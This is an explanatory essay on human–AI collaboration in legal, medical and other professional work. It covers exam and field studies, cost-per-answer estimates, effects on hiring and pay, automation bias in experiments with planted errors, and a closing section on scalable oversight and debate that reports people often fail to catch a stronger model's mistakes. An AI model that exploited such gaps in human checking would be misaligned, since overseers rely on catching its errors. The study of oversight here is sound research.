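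Synergy is still possible when the person is weaker than the AI overall. If the person's mistakes on the hotel reviews were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two was right in about 88% of cases, so someone who always knew which to believe would have easily beaten the AI. The Pakistani trial had similar room for improvement, since physicians did better than GPT-4o in 31% of cases.

A written exam answer has many parts, and the condition applies to each. A student who could never have solved a case may still notice that the model has misread a date in the facts. Correcting the date improves the answer, as long as the student doesn't make another part worse.

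One way to avoid bad choices is to decide in advance who does what. In the 2026 synthesis, both the gain and synergy were higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

People may also learn to recognise a model's mistakes if they find out which answers were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and finds tentative evidence of higher synergy where participants received such feedback, though most studies didn't provide it. People taking an exam usually get no feedback until it is over, so exam experiments may understate what a professional could achieve with a model after months of seeing where it fails.

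Choi and Schwarcz suggest, based on their exam results, that it may become advantageous to remove people entirely from some tasks. That makes sense where nobody involved can recognise the model's mistakes and only the average score matters. But it doesn't follow that people should be removed from every task on which the AI alone currently outscores people using it, because some of them could learn to use it better.

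### Whether weak performers gain most

Several large experiments have found that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers. In a study of 758 consultants that Cruces and colleagues summarise, AI improved the work of the weaker performers by about 43% and that of the top half by 17%. In another, 5,172 customer-support agents got an AI assistant. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% to 34% more issues per hour, while the most experienced hardly improved. Percentages exaggerate such contrasts somewhat, because the same gain in points is a larger percentage of a low score than of a high one.

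The Argentine trial by Cruces and colleagues measured levelling in standard deviations instead. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less. With AI, the difference was 0.14, about three quarters smaller.

There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose everyone moves the same fraction *s* of the way from their own score to the AI's:

**gain = *s* × (AI's score − person's unaided score)**

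If the AI scores 75 and *s* is one half, a person who would have scored 40 gains 17.5 points and reaches 57.5. Someone at 70 gains 2.5 points, and someone at 85 loses 5. Weaker performers gain most because they are furthest below the AI. No one loses points once the model scores higher than everyone, which would fit Schwarcz's observation that GPT-4 hurt some strong students while later tools helped students at every level.

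In this simple model, the Argentine participants moved about three quarters of the way to the assistant's level. Their chat records fit the model reasonably well, because people who relied heavily on the assistant scored well even with little effort of their own. The fraction varied slightly between people, though. Those with more education wrote more detailed prompts and used the assistant somewhat more effectively, which helps explain why some of the gap remained.

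The gap between less and more educated participants also partly returned when they answered follow-up questions about the task without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.20 standard deviations below their more educated counterparts, but 0.17 above people with the same education who had never had it. So AI narrowed the gap in the written answers much more than the gap in what people could do afterwards.

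Weak performers may also seem to benefit more from AI only because they use it more. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, usage was 39.3% among the lowest-rated agents and 18.3% among the highest-rated. If using AI added 10 points to anyone's work, access to it would add an average of 3.9 points in the first group and 1.8 in the second, which would look like levelling even though every user benefited equally. Differences in usage can't explain the Argentine result, because 81% of the less educated participants used the assistant, compared with 86% of the more educated.

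AI doesn't always help weaker performers most. Cruces and colleagues also cite data on more than 160,000 programmers, in which the experienced ones gained most, and a university debating competition. The stronger debaters gained most there, perhaps partly because a debater can't simply hand in the AI's answer. In Anand and Idan's Texas trial of self-study with ChatGPT, AI narrowed the differences between students with high and low grades, but students who were already good at working with AI gained much more than those who weren't. Unequal dropout makes both findings less certain.

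### Regression to the mean

Researchers often look for levelling by grouping people by a first score and checking how each group does next. This can be very misleading because a high first score is partly luck, such as a familiar topic or a generous grader. Even if nothing has changed, people who scored high therefore tend to score lower next time, and people who scored low tend to score higher.

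If two tests have the same average and spread, the expected result is

**expected second score = average + reliability × (first score − average)**

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from luck. Suppose students take a test twice without AI, the average is 60 both times, and the reliability is 0.6. A student who scored 80 the first time can expect 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 72 the second time, a loss of 8 points. A student who scored 40 can expect 60 − 0.6 × 20 = 48, a gain of 8 points.

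Now suppose AI adds exactly 10 points to everyone's second score.

| Student | First score | Second score without AI | Second score with AI | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 72 | 82 | 2 | 10 |
| Weak | 40 | 48 | 58 | 18 | 10 |

A researcher who compares only the first and second scores will conclude that AI helps weak students nine times as much as strong ones. To find the true gain, the researcher needs a control group that takes the second test without AI. Strong students score 82 with AI and 72 without it, and weak students score 58 with AI and 48 without it, so both gain 10 points.

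The 2023 Minnesota exam study is fully exposed to regression to the mean, because every student worked without AI first and with GPT-4 second. If scores follow a bell curve and the reliability was 0.6, students who ranked between the 80th and 95th percentile on the first exam would drop roughly 15 to 17 percentile points on average on a second exam, even without AI. The top students in the study dropped about 20 points, so regression to the mean could account for most of their loss. It would raise the bottom students by a similar amount, but they rose about 45 points, so GPT-4 probably did help them. The actual reliability of these exams is unknown, and if it was higher than 0.6, more of the change would be due to GPT-4.

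The Minnesota revision task of 2025 has the same weakness, since everyone revised with AI. The "substantial decline" that Bergenholtz and colleagues report among strong students at Aarhus has it too. But compared with the study's control group, strong students with GPT-4 showed no clear loss.

The other evidence is less vulnerable to regression to the mean. The Minnesota drafting trial compared students who had GPT-4 for a task with students who didn't, so regression affected both groups, although its test for levelling has other problems. Cruces and colleagues also had a control group, and they sorted people by education instead of by a first score that luck could have raised or lowered. The German study's paired estimate isn't affected either, because the researchers didn't choose those 23 people for scoring high or low. But they didn't publish gains by level of training, so the study can't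 show whether AI helped its weaker participants more.

### Ceilings and marking scales

A maximum score can also create the appearance of levelling. If AI improved everyone's answer by 20 points on a scale that ends at 100, a student at 50 would gain all 20, but a student at 90 could gain only 10. This is a **ceiling effect**, and a control group doesn't remove it, because the maximum limits strong students' scores much more with AI than without it. The ceiling was severe in the training trial at Gap, where 62% of the control group's individual documents earned full marks.

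The 10-point scale used by Bergenholtz and colleagues probably did little to limit strong students' gains, although the researchers expected it to. Strong students without GPT-4 averaged only 5.8 on the second task, which left plenty of room to improve. Cruces and colleagues tested their tasks in advance to check that they were neither too easy nor too hard, and scores in the AI group were still well spread out, so a ceiling on scores is unlikely to explain why the education gap narrowed so much in Argentina.

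Even without a ceiling, the choice of scale can affect who seems to gain most. With the conversion key that Nagl and colleagues used for the German cases, a point above the pass mark of 50 raises the grade much more than a point below it. If a layperson improves from 25 points to 45 and a trainee from 60 to 70, the layperson gains twice as many points but still fails, while the trainee gains about three grades.

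## What the gains imply for the cost and value of professional work

Employers and clients care about scores partly because somebody has to redo a bad answer. With some assumptions about pay and time, we can use the pass rates in the German study to estimate roughly what an acceptable answer costs. By this estimate AI is far cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on how long people need to check its work, which the study did not measure.

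### The cost of one acceptable answer

**Cost per acceptable answer = (wage × hours + AI cost) / pass rate**

The part in brackets is the cost of one attempt. Dividing by the pass rate adds the cost of failed attempts. If half of all answers fail, it takes two attempts on average to get one that passes, so an acceptable answer costs twice as much as an attempt.

Nagl and colleagues recorded that an answer from Claude Opus 4.7, the highest-scoring model in the German study, cost about $0.15 and took 73 seconds. They did not publish how long people took to write their answers. The following illustration uses the study's pass rates and assumes that everyone used the full two hours allowed, that an hour of their time costs $50, and that each co-created answer used $0.15 worth of AI.

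| Who writes | Cost of one attempt | Pass rate | Cost per acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, unaided | $100.00 | 52% | $192 |
| Person with AI | $100.15 | 88% | $114 |
| Opus 4.7 alone, unchecked | $0.15 | 93% | $0.16 |

An acceptable answer costs 41% less with AI than without it. A different wage would hardly change this percentage, because people spend the same time with and without AI, and the AI costs almost nothing compared with their wages. The percentage depends much more on how long people take with AI. If they needed only one hour, an acceptable answer would cost $57, a saving of 70%.

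The saving also depends on who grades. Human graders marked only some of the answers, and 63% of their marks for unaided work were passes, compared with 87% for co-created work. At these rates, the cost is $159 for unaided work and $115 for co-created work, so the saving falls to just over a quarter.

A pass is also a low standard for work that a client pays for. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it earns at least 65 points. If scores follow a bell curve, about 14% of unaided answers and 52% of co-created ones would meet this standard. Each acceptable answer would then cost about $700 unaided and $190 with AI, so AI saves more when the standard is higher.

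### How long a check can take

An answer that someone wants to rely on really costs more than sixteen cents, because a person has to check it first. Without the cost of checking, the formula favours very cheap models even if they usually fail. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small Chinese model, cost $0.001 per answer and passed 47% of the time, so an acceptable answer from it costs a fifth of a cent. Once people check the work, however, a model's accuracy matters far more than its price. If someone who earns $50 an hour spends half an hour checking each answer, an acceptable one costs $53 from DeepSeek and $27 from Opus.

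The break-even point is the checking time at which Opus alone costs as much per acceptable answer as a person writing with AI. It depends on how long co-creation takes and on the checker's pay. The writer's pay is $50 an hour throughout the table.

| Time to write with AI | Break-even, checker earns $50 an hour | Break-even, checker earns $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 127 minutes | 42 minutes |
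| 1 hour | 63 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 32 minutes | 11 minutes |

If co-creation takes the full two hours and the checker is paid no more than the writer, the AI alone is cheaper even if checking takes longer than writing. But firms usually have senior people check juniors' work. If writers with AI need only half an hour, a senior checker has just 11 minutes before the AI alone stops being cheaper. That is very little time to check a legal opinion of about 1,400 words, the average length of Opus's answers.

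This comparison is unfair to the AI working alone in one respect, because co-created answers can also fail and need checking. If a checker paid $150 an hour spends 30 minutes on each co-created answer that took two hours to write, an acceptable answer costs $199. Opus would then be cheaper as long as each of its answers took less than 74 minutes to check.

On the other hand, 93% may overstate the AI's pass rate. Opus answered only 15 cases and failed one, so its true rate on such cases could plausibly be as low as 70%. It passed 76% of the benchmark's 581 published cases, some from state exams. With half an hour of checking at $50 an hour, a 76% pass rate would raise the cost per acceptable answer from $27 to about $33, still far below $114.

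The formula also assumes that the checker catches every failed answer and that a second attempt at a case is as likely to pass as the first. A model that gets a case wrong once may well do so again. Undetected errors could be much more expensive than detected ones. If 7% of answers fail and a half-hour check catches half of those, checking prevents 3.5 failures per hundred answers. At $25 per check, it pays for itself once the average failure costs more than about $700. A missed deadline or a void contract can easily cost a client more than that.

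The calculation leaves out the cost of liability insurance, software, and the time spent finding clients, questioning them and explaining the advice to them. These costs remain even if the draft is free.

### What is left for the person

In the German study, people with AI scored about the same as the leading models did alone. If that holds in practice, a client who pays a professional for two hours of drafting with AI gets work that is, on average, no better than the model's own. The professional's time would be worth more spent checking the draft, provided they can recognise what is wrong with it.

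People would also still have to identify the problem to solve, which is already stated in an exam case. A real client may ask about ending a lease when the urgent problem is a tax bill, or may leave out an email that ruins the case. A model can suggest questions, but someone has to notice when the client's answers are inconsistent.

A professional who takes responsibility for a text can add value even without changing it. A client can sue a lawyer for bad advice, and a court can punish one for citing an invented precedent. If rules require a licensed professional to sign the work, firms will keep paying for that signature. Its price will depend on how many people can legally provide it and how much risk they take on.

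Ash Khanna of General Assembly, a company that sells AI training, says that "producing work is becoming a commodity" and that clients now pay extra for accountability and judgment. The quote appears in Law360's *AI Set To Transform Junior Lawyer Roles, Survey Finds*, which reports on General Assembly's February 2026 survey of 258 leaders of consulting, accounting and law firms. In the survey, 83% of law firms planned to hire or train people for new AI roles within a year. That figure measures plans rather than actual hiring or training, and General Assembly profits from such training.

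The opposing view is that exam results are weak evidence about jobs. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) points out that a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions all day. It also cites a 2011 New York Times headline about cheaper software replacing armies of expensive lawyers. The objection is about how much of the job resembles an exam, so it doesn't depend on how good the models are. They have become much better at legal writing since the essay, which dates from the time of GPT-4.

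If a quarter of a lawyer's working time goes on tasks like the German cases, cutting the cost of those tasks by 41% would lower the cost of the whole job by about 10%. Even if AI did those tasks perfectly and for free, the saving could not exceed 25% unless AI also helped with the lawyer's other work. The objection is therefore a good reason not to expect a 41% saving on legal fees, but a weaker reason to expect no effect, since a 10% saving across a profession would be a lot of money.

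### Productivity in customer support and accounting

Field studies avoid this problem because they measure real work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that novices gained most. Their employer, a large software company, gave different agents access at different times to an AI assistant that followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, which lowers the labour cost per issue by about 13%.

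Agents with two months' experience who used AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Agents who used AI also seem to have learned from it, since they were still more productive than before they had it when the software stopped giving suggestions during outages. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on how many people the company wanted to employ. They point out that a company could respond to such results by hiring more novices, who are now more useful, or by developing AI that replaces them. We therefore can't predict what happens to pay from even a clear productivity gain.

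Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie surveyed 277 accountants in 2025 and analysed records from 79 small and mid-sized companies. They found that AI use was associated with 55% more client support per week and monthly accounts ready 7.5 days sooner. Accountants also moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality, as one would expect when routine work gets cheaper.

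These figures are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the accountants chose whether to use AI. The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) notes that almost all of those surveyed either worked for the researchers' partner company or used its software. These accountants may have been more comfortable with technology than most, and those who adopted AI may already have been more productive.

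Senior accountants gained more from AI than juniors did, whereas in customer support experience did not increase the gains. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants stepped in when the system reported low confidence, while juniors often accepted its output even when it was flagged as uncertain. CFO Dive reports that Choi and Xie conclude AI augments accountants' judgment rather than replacing it. Their conclusion describes how these accountants worked, but data on people who use the software can't show whether their firms will need as many accountants in future.

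### Hiring and pay since ChatGPT

The largest study of hiring suggests that junior staff have lost out. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025; updated May 2026) uses the résumés of about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. In the October 2025 version, they found that junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms compared with other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. The adopting firms mostly hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing the ones they had.

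Pay shows a similar pattern. IESE Business School's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025, updated October 2026) describes research by Mireia Giné, José Azar and Javier Sanz-Espín. They found that wages and moves between jobs have declined since the launch of ChatGPT in the industries most exposed to AI, especially among junior employees.

Neither study randomly assigned AI to firms or industries. A firm that advertises for AI specialists may be restructuring for other reasons, and technology companies cut back after a hiring boom around the time ChatGPT appeared. A general downturn is a less convincing explanation because juniors lost more than seniors within the same firms, though firms often stop hiring juniors first in ordinary downturns too. Both studies also cover far more than law, medicine and consulting.

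The figures for professional services alone are harder to interpret. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) finds that the sector's share of job advertisements declined gradually after 2019, reaching 11.6% in 2025. AI may have contributed recently, but it can't have started the decline, which began three years before ChatGPT's release. PwC also finds that professional-services workers with AI skills earn 67% more than people in comparable roles without them, according to HRD's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*. Much of that premium may reflect other differences between these workers, so learning AI skills may raise a worker's pay by much less.

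HRD also reports that Wall Street banks are pressing major law firms to cut their fees because of AI. If the banks succeed, much of the saving will go to clients rather than lawyers. At firms that bill by the hour, a lawyer who finishes a task in half the time brings in half the money for it, unless the firm raises its hourly rate or sets a fixed price.

A firm that hires fewer juniors may later lack people who can check the work. Bloomberg Government's *AI Quietly Rewrites Professional Services Firms’ Talent Model* (2026), a commentary, argues that AI is eroding the years of repetitive work through which firms have trained and selected future partners. Each firm can save money now by leaving the training to others, but if most firms do so, experienced checkers will become scarce and expensive.

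### Narrower gaps and the pay premium for skill

If AI lets less skilled people do nearly the same work as more skilled ones, employers have less reason to pay more for skill. The Argentine trial by Cruces and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much less. In that trial, AI closed about three quarters of the performance gap between education groups. As part of the task, participants had to identify the root cause of a business problem. Dividing the average time on the whole task by the share of participants who found the cause gives the working time per correct diagnosis, much like the cost formula.

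| Group | Average time | Found the cause | Minutes per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less education, no AI | 10.7 minutes | 50% | 21.6 |
| More education, no AI | 10.4 minutes | 65% | 16.1 |
| Less education, with AI | 9.7 minutes | 84% | 11.6 |
| More education, with AI | 8.9 minutes | 88% | 10.1 |

Without AI, less educated participants needed 34% more time per correct diagnosis than more educated ones, so an employer who cared only about diagnoses could pay the more educated group up to 34% more per hour. With AI, the difference was 14%. Less educated participants with AI also did much better on the whole task than more educated participants without it, so an employer choosing between these two options would do better to hire less educated people and give them the AI assistant.

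Cruces and colleagues warn against treating their results as predictions about wages. Everyone in the treated group had the same assistant and a short tutorial, while in real workplaces more educated people are more likely to use AI. The trial also measured a task that took about ten minutes on average, while employers pay for what people can do over years. Participants who got a lot of help from the assistant but spent little time on the task did as well on it as those who spent longer, but scored about 0.67 standard deviations lower when they had to explain the problem without AI. Employers would still have reason to pay for understanding if they need someone to defend the answer in a meeting.

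In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) try to estimate AI's effects across the whole labour market. In their model, AI can automate a task, make everyone faster at it, or *simplify* it so that it requires less skill. Simplification lets people compete for jobs they previously lacked the skill to do. The model then calculates how workers change occupations and how wages adjust.

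In the middle scenario for AI progress, the ratio of high wages (90th percentile) to low wages (10th percentile) falls by 24%, so high earners who made five times as much as low earners would now make 3.8 times as much. Average wages rise by 28%. Verbal skills lose the most value, and law is among the degrees that become worth less. If the model also includes the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the wage ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%.

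Althoff and Reichardt included simplification in their model because experiments, including the Argentine one, had found larger gains for less skilled people, and they used language models to rate how much AI could simplify each task. Their model is therefore not independent evidence that AI reduces inequality, but it does estimate how much such gains could matter once people change jobs. Workers in the model build skills by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them, so they learn less when AI makes the tasks easier. The experiments are too short to detect this loss of learning.

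Juniors gain most from AI in many trials, but hiring data show that firms that adopt it hire fewer of them. These findings are compatible because the trials measure how well people do a task they have all been given, while a firm can decide it no longer needs a junior for that task. A fall in junior lawyers' pay could even reduce inequality across the economy, because junior lawyers are highly skilled compared with most workers.

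### Why legal practice has changed little

The savings are large on paper, but Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* that legal practice has changed little, partly because it takes effort to understand what AI writes. When a problem is complex or unfamiliar, lawyers, especially junior ones, often struggle to understand the AI's answer deeply enough to judge whether it is any good. They also need that understanding to advise a client or adapt the argument when a judge objects.

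An earlier version of the essay, from May 2025, stresses that a memo can be hard to evaluate for someone who has not worked through the cases it cites, even if they are all real. In the cost formula, the draft is nearly free but checking it takes a long time. If a lawyer needs two hours to understand a memo that would have taken two hours to write with AI, most of the saving is gone. If a senior lawyer has to check it, having AI write the memo alone becomes the more expensive option.

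Schwarcz's later trial complicates this explanation. Students who had used Gemini to synthesise unfamiliar legal sources later wrote better memos without it, which would be surprising if AI answers were especially hard to understand. But they had been told to check its output against a short packet of sources, so the trial tested AI more as a study aid than as a substitute for reading. In his interview with the American Arbitration Association, Schwarcz also says that lawyers' training in asking follow-up questions and testing hypotheticals is well suited to using AI. He thinks many firms hesitate because of risks such as invented sources, breaches of confidentiality and damage to lawyers' judgment.

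The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI will not make legal help cheaper by default, for reasons that don't depend on how lawyers think. Many US rules allow only lawyers to do legal work, which limits what an AI company can offer directly to consumers. In litigation, if both sides can produce more arguments with little effort, each side has more to answer. Judges and lawyers also still have to take part in many steps, however quickly a model writes.

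In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, give more practical reasons against using AI: the price of the tools, office policies, confidentiality and disappointing results. Several wanted a system that keeps case data inside the office. Court orders that protect evidence sometimes forbid them to use AI even to transcribe a recording, and a better model or faster checking wouldn't change that.

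A firm could test how much the effort of understanding matters by giving lawyers memos on unfamiliar problems, some written by colleagues and some by AI, and timing how long the lawyers need before they can answer a partner's questions about each memo. If the AI memos take much longer, Schwarcz and colleagues have found a real obstacle. If the times are about the same, rules, billing and confidentiality are more likely to be holding firms back.

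## Checking work that was written with AI

Paying a person to check AI-written work makes sense only if that person finds the mistakes. Someone who writes with AI is also the first to check the work, and a higher average score doesn't show that they are good at finding mistakes. The score can rise simply because the model writes well, while the remaining errors become harder to see.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 unaided answers contain a serious error. Many of those 20 look weak, so a supervisor catches 15 and five reach the client. With AI, only ten answers contain a serious error and the average score goes up. But those ten read as smoothly as the other 90, so the supervisor catches only three. Seven errors now reach the client, two more than without AI.

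These numbers are invented, and none of the exam experiments measured how many errors a later reader would miss. The German study gives some reason to worry, because human graders agreed least about the co-created answers and LLM judges failed their test on AI-written ones. The best evidence on whether people notice a model's mistakes comes from experiments in which researchers planted the mistakes.

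### Physicians and radiologists with planted errors

**Automation bias** is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A lawyer makes the first kind by accepting a model's wrong filing deadline despite having the correct one on file, and the second by overlooking a claim because the model never mentioned it. Experiments with planted errors mostly measure errors of commission.

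Researchers plant errors because a model's natural mistakes tend to occur on hard cases, which people might get wrong anyway. If researchers choose at random which cases get bad advice, those cases are on average as hard as the ones with good advice, so a difference in accuracy shows the effect of the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. One group received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

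Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Their first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages understate the harm done by a single piece of wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the errors did not lower scores on those cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on the flawed ones. Also, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal digest for physicians.

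Everyone in the trial had access to AI, so we can't tell from it whether flawed advice is worse than none. A tool can mislead its users and still raise their average score, and that may have happened here. These physicians scored 73.3% when half of the AI's recommendations contained errors, while physicians without AI in the other Pakistani trial averaged only 42.6% on a similar rubric. The comparison is loose because the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty.

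Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
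|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases might underestimate the value of experience. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how often a real product would mislead them.

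The order of work matters too. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgment. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored slightly higher than those who saw it second, although the difference could be due to chance. These findings are compatible because deferring to a model that is usually right raises the average score, but also makes people less likely to catch its mistakes.

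### Right and wrong answers from the same chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) included an unaided group, which the physician trial lacked. They used seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

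In the first study, 121 people solved the problems alone and 238 could also consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. A third study, with 450 people, tested whether motivation would help. Some participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after each problem whether they had solved it.

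| Share of problems solved | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third study, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third study, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The first row shows how an average can mislead. The chatbot was right about half the time, so people with access to it solved roughly 51% of the problems, 5 points more than people without it. But when the chatbot was wrong, they did much worse than people without it. With these figures, any chatbot that is right more than about 36% of the time would raise the average.

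People consulted the chatbot on about half of the problems. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. The 80% figure somewhat exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure. If the chatbot affected only the problems on which people consulted it, the drop on those problems was about 27 points.

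People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%). Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not clearly less confident. This matters to later readers because a writer's confidence is one of the few signs of whether an answer needs a closer look.

Bonuses and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong AI advice, from 20% to 42%. People who got them also solved more problems in every condition, and did much better when working alone. Wrong advice still lowered their scores by 19 points compared with having no AI, while it lowered scores by 12 points among people who got no bonuses or feedback. The unaided scores in this study come from only one problem per person, so the difference between 12 and 19 points may be due to chance.

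A second study gave some people only 30 seconds per problem. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on problems the chatbot got wrong was 20% without the limit and 12% with it. A professional with a deadline may be especially poor at catching AI errors. But these were trick questions, and the chatbot's wrong answer was always the one most likely to fool people. A lawyer reading a memo in a familiar area of law has more knowledge to draw on.

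### Judging answers one could not have written

In 2022, human checking seemed more promising. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studied how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem called **scalable oversight**. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, gave participants two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions from many academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY asks about long texts, which participants had too little time to read properly. Participants could chat with a language model that they knew to be unreliable.

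On both sets, people using the model did substantially better than the model alone and better than people alone. This was positive synergy, in the terms used for the exam experiments. It suggested that people could get good answers from a model without having to trust it.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, partly because the model was much weaker than current ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

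Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the others, for a score of about 55. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person uses the model's answers only for the 60 questions they don't know, they score 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76. This is higher than either would score alone, even though the person never checked any of the model's answers. With a newer model that gets 95% right, the person would score 97 the same way, so the gain over the model alone shrinks from 16 points to 2, and it disappears if the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

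In support of this explanation, Recchia and colleagues found that people were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This evidence is only suggestive, because people probably exchange more messages about harder questions. The explanation also doesn't cover QuALITY, where people may have contributed something else.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

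In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online got 55% of questions right before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying its original answers. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options, which made them more accurate where its original answer was wrong but did not clearly raise their overall score.

The researchers read the 72 conversations after which someone answered correctly even though the model's original answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, the person had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the solution from its replies to different questions, or both. In another 20, the model had changed to the correct answer. Looking for contradictions is a useful checking skill, but it won't work when the model is consistently wrong.

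The second experiment gave people a much better chance to check the AI's answers. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of web research on each. Half also got a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. Participants with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. Each person spent up to 16 hours on research, and on average did no better than they would have by accepting every answer unread. A separate group of ten people, who had web search but not GPT-4's answers, also scored 73%. The researchers had not assigned this small group at random, but two of its members outscored all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers.

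On average, the research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to **confirmation bias**, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. For example, if an answer contains five true statements and one false step, someone who looks up only the true statements may come to trust the conclusion, even though it depends on the false step. Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so the research had some value, but on average it did not raise their accuracy above the model's.

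Lack of expertise is a better explanation than lack of motivation, because participants in the second wave earned $15 for every correct answer. They were non-experts judging specialist questions, and a contract lawyer would presumably do better on contract law. The finding applies most directly to juniors and to people working outside their field, who also have the most to gain from AI.

Other researchers have tried to give the checker better tools. In **debate**, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work in which a model's criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the model sometimes invented problems. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight methods, in which debate did best but every method succeeded less often as the supervised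 system became stronger. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method that had made human judges more accurate than they were when simply shown a leading model's preferred answer and its reasoning.

### Whether using AI weakens the skills needed to check it

A checker who loses the ability to solve a problem alone will probably also get worse at spotting a bad solution. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few minutes of working with AI makes people perform worse without it. In three experiments, the first two on fractions and the third on reading comprehension, one group worked on a series of problems with a GPT-5 assistant and a control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

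| Experiment | Assigned (AI / control) | Analysed (AI / control) | Solved alone at the end (AI / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 191 / 163 | 185 / 120 | 57% / 74% |
| 2, fractions | 349 / 318 | 308 / 277 | 71% / 77% |
| 3, reading | 104 / 97 | 85 / 83 | 76% / 89% |

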